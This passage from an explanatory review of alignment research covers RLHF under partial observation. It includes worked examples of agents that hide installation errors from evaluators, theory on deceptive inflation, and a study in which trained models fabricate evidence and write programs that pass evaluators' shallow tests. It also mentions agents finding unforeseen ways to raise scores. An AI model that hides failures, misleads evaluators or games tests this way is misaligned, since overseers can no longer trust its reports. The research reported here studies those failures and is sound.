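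All the successful methods needed correct answers to combined problems, which is a difficulty for partial supervision. A program could supply these answers for strings and lists, but two specialists might not be able to for a question about interacting drugs. The combined problems can be smaller than the ones the model will have to solve, since practice on pairs of functions also helped with three and four. Two doctors who can answer a two-step question together might therefore help train a model for longer ones.

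### Invented facts and small models

The simulated experts are much simpler than people. They never made mistakes in the generalization test, but a real expert's error could spoil every combined answer that relied on it.

Invented facts are also arbitrary. Nothing about Glimmerhold suggests where it died, so a model has to memorise the answer. Real knowledge is more connected, which could make facts easier to combine than in the experiment. For example, a model that knows some chemistry might suspect that two drugs interact even if no text mentions the enzyme. But real experts use different words for the same thing, and a model may fail to notice that a cardiologist and an oncologist are describing the same enzyme.

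Most of the models were small by current standards. Abreu and colleagues used GPT-2, released in 2019, for denoising and selection. They report that in preliminary tests, larger models were only slightly better at combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step, which is consistent with earlier research. Results are more encouraging for somewhat larger models that write out their reasoning. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part maths problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

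Current models usually write out their reasoning on hard questions, so the result of over 60% is a better guide to their performance than the 34%. Neither figure measures how well a large model would combine the knowledge of real specialists. To measure that, researchers would need questions that no single specialist can answer but that can be answered another way, such as by an experiment or a panel of specialists working together.

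## When evaluators cannot see what the system did

People who supervise an AI agent may see only its final report or a log, not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF in this situation rewards whatever makes the evaluator believe that things went well, and sometimes the easiest way to achieve that is to hide what went wrong.

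### An agent that hides its errors

In the main example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The CUDA installation may fail. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure.

If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely.

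| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log entry about CUDA | True value | Value the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| failed and logged the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| stopped | None | 1 | −2 |
| failed and hid the error | None | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worth one point less than the logged one because the evaluator dislikes concealment. The evaluator would score the hidden failure −5 if they knew about it, but the silent log gets −2, the average of 1 and −5.

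If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator rates it correctly. An agent that hides its errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors, even though the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

A somewhat more suspicious evaluator wouldn't stop the agent from hiding errors. If $p$ is the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure, the evaluator expects a silent log to be worth $1 - 6p$. This is better than the −4 for an error message unless $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

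The evaluator goes wrong by judging the log without knowing how this particular agent behaves. Someone who knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid its errors would read every silent log as a failure. The paper shows that a perfect reasoner with exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour would give correct feedback on average. Real evaluators lack that knowledge, and the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training.

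### Inflated results and costly displays

Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can go wrong here in two ways. Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy, or way of behaving, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value the evaluator expects from what they see. The two are related by

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is how much the evaluator overrates the results on average, and $E^{-}$ is how much they underrate them. For the agent that hides its errors, the evaluator overrates half the results by 3 points, so $E^{+}$ is 1.5 and the equation reads 4.5 = 3 + 1.5 − 0.

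A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, it makes the evaluator overrate it more (higher $E^{+}$) and gets better ratings (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). The agent doesn't need to intend any deception. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $E^{-}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy. It makes the evaluator underrate it less, but doing so makes the outcome worse.

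By the theorem, the top-rated policy must show at least one of these failures if it is not truly the best and the best policy doesn't get the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The top-rated policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher $E^{+}$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^{-}$, which is overjustification, or both.

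Informing the evaluator can be a failure. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave the student with no plan.

The paper's second example has an agent install the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the agent can produce a long record that the evaluator would rather not read. Stopping after Python scores 0 points, a quiet success 5, a success with the long record 4, and a failure −1. With a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best, averaging 2 points.

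If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, a silent log looks worth 0.5 points. The quiet installation then appears to be worth (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 on average, and the installation with the long record (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so training favours the long record. If the evaluator instead thinks the chance is 90%, a silent log looks worth 4.5 points, and the agent can earn that every time by not installing NumPy.

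Making evaluators more suspicious therefore does not always help. In the CUDA example, suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would rate stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging any failure averages −2.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would suspect it of hiding a failure if it stopped.

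### What feedback leaves open when beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats the evaluator's judgment of a log as a judgment of what really happened. If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues ask how much developers could then learn from the feedback about what the evaluator values.

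Write the evaluator's beliefs as a table $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible course of events. Each row lists how likely the evaluator thinks each course of events is, given that log. If $G$ lists the true values, $\mathbf{B}G$ lists the values the evaluator expects from each log. Unlimited comparisons between logs reveal $\mathbf{B}G$ except for a constant, since adding the same amount to everything changes no comparison. Another set of values $\tilde{G}$ fits the feedback equally well exactly when

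$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in values that averages to zero under every row of beliefs. $G'$ must also be a change that rewards for the individual states along the way could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity.

A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are actually worth 11, but the evaluator would give the same feedback if a success with error messages switched off were worth 111 and a success with them left on were worth −89, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those wrong values would always switch off error messages. Comparing more logs can't rule out the wrong values, even though the developers know exactly what the evaluator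 believes.

The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. We can work out the value of stopping after Python from logs that the evaluator can't misread, and then the value of a quiet success from the rating of the silent log. If the evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time and rates the silent log 0.5 points above stopping, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than stopping.

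Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with training that used the simulated evaluator's true beliefs. Systems trained with standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four reported settings, while those trained using the beliefs learned the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the system still hid errors because the feedback remained ambiguous. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also construct a case where some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

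When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. But developers may need to know those beliefs quite precisely. In the NumPy example, if they assumed that the evaluator believed the chance of success was 5% when the evaluator actually believed it was 10%, they would conclude that a quiet success was worth 10 points more than stopping, when the true difference was 5.

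### Adding evaluators with different beliefs

All of these results concern one evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove nothing about panels, but applying their theorem to each member separately gives a result for panels. This assumes that the members want the same things and differ only in what they see or believe, that each judgement is recorded with the member's name, and that the developers know each member's beliefs.

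Let $\mathbf{B}_j$ be the belief table of member $j$. A change $D$ in the values leaves all of that member's comparisons the same only if it moves all their expected values by the same amount. It stays hidden from the whole panel only if this is true of everyone:

$$\mathbf{B}_j D = c_j \quad \text{for every member } j$$

The constant $c_j$ can differ between members because each member compares logs only with other logs, not with a common standard. If every member can recognise at least one particular course of events with certainty, the constants must all be equal. Apart from this shared constant, which is harmless, the only changes that stay hidden are then those in every member's ambiguity. Adding a member can reduce what stays hidden and never increases it, but adding someone with the same beliefs as an existing member changes nothing.

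Suppose two evaluators read the silent CUDA log differently. The trusting one thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure rather than stopping, and the suspicious one thinks there is an 80% chance. If a logged failure is worth 0, stopping is truly worth 5 and hiding a failure is worth −1. The trusting evaluator then rates silence at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8, and the suspicious one rates it at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

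The trusting evaluator's rating alone would also fit a world where stopping is worth 4 and hiding a failure 3. With both ratings and both sets of beliefs, the developers have two equations for two unknowns:

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 3.8, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2$$

The only solution is $a = 5$ for stopping and $b = -1$ for hiding a failure. Neither evaluator saw a hidden failure, but their combined evaluations show that it is worse than an honest one.

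Suppose each evaluator makes half of the comparisons and nobody records who made which. By the usual formula for preferences, the trusting evaluator prefers a silent log to an error message 97.8% of the time and the suspicious one 55.0% of the time, so the pooled figure is 76.4%. If stopping were worth −1 and hiding a failure were worth 5, the two evaluators' ratings would swap, and the pooled figure would still be 76.4%. Comparing the silent log with a successful installation wouldn't help, because the swap leaves that pooled figure unchanged too. The developers therefore couldn't tell whether the panel wanted the agent to hide its failures, even though they would know both evaluators' beliefs.

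Pooling doesn't always destroy this information. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues study a related problem in which the developers know what happened but not what the evaluator observed, and so have only averages over the possible observations. They can sometimes work out the original choices from those averages. Whether this is possible with pooled judgements also depends on the case, so a panel's developers should record who made each judgement, which takes almost no effort.

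Recording which evaluator made each choice doesn't help if training ignores what the evaluators believe. A standard reward model trained on the pooled choices would score silence above an honest error message, even though one of the two evaluators is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

### Working out what evaluators believe

Finding out what each evaluator believes is much harder than recording their names. The CUDA example has only eight possible courses of events, but a real agent's work has far too many for anyone to assign a probability to each. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, general properties that the evaluator cares about. For code, these might be whether it works, how simple it is and whether it has a security flaw.

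A 2017 experiment illustrates the idea. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped it and approved. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

In their model, the evaluator's rating of an observation $o$ is

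$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_o(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

where $\epsilon_o(\omega)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it. The developers work out $R$ from the ratings, then apply it to the features that are really present.

Suppose an evaluator reviews several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since they never believe they are looking at a flaw, their ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are. Even values that reward security flaws would fit the ratings perfectly. Suppose the evaluator then reviews another piece of code that differs from the one with the missed flaw only in having a flaw they notice. If they rate this new piece −8 and the earlier one 2, a flaw must be worth −10. The developers can then correct the earlier piece's rating to −8, although the evaluator still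 hasn't noticed its flaw.

More generally, the method works if the features of every possible output can be written as a weighted combination of what the evaluator believed about the examples they saw. The evaluator can be wrong about many of the examples, as long as the developers know what the evaluator believed.

This requires developers to know which features the evaluator cares about, which ones the evaluator believes are present, and which are actually present. To correct the rating of the flawed code, a person or system must already have detected the flaw. Telling the evaluator about the flaw would often be simpler, although this wouldn't work if the evaluator couldn't understand it.

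Lang and Forré show that the developers' list of features can differ from the evaluator's and be much longer, provided that the evaluator's features and beliefs can be calculated from it by weighted sums. They suggest using the internal activity of a capable AI model as this list, because earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns there. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator.

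A longer list also makes it harder to determine the values, since the ratings have to cover more features. And the instruction to think like a human may not work as intended. Lang and Forré point out that a model can imitate a person's answers without its internal activity changing to match that person's beliefs. A model that internally represents the security flaw but answers as if it had missed it would mislead the developers about what the evaluator believed. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. For a panel, developers would need to do all this for each member.

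### An experiment with misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes real people worse at judging a model's answers. The evaluators could see the whole answer but had little time to check it.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers had correct answers and complete sets of tests, so they could check the verdicts.

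The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other from a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. The students typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

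| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after RLHF | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

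The evaluators did not try less hard after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

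When models were instead trained on the correct answers, their wrong answers misled people far less often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF would do the same. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the model to exploit, and may account for much of the reported effect. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

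This is a serious problem for the study, because its main contribution was to show that models learn to mislead people under normal training, without anyone intending it. The verdicts still came from real people, so the study remains useful evidence that a model trained on a bad reward can fool careful readers and programmers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

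*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled with statements that were literally true. The study found increases in other settings too. This fits the idea that ratings can improve while honesty gets worse, but the study measured the style of responses and didn't test whether people could still spot a wrong answer.

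Wen, Zhong and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, much weaker than today's. A more capable model could have less to gain from misleading evaluators, because it can do the task properly more often. But it would also be better at finding what an evaluator overlooks, much as Anthropic's Claude agents found unforeseen ways to raise their scores.

One possible remedy is to delay the evaluator's feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what would happen if a person followed the model's advice, then showing the evaluator the outcome before asking for feedback. A shopper who learns that the recommended camera lacks a feature they needed will no longer reward the confident sales pitch. This would also help with the silent CUDA log, because the user's next program would fail to run. It would help much less with a security flaw that nobody discovers for years, and the simulation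 has to predict the consequences correctly.
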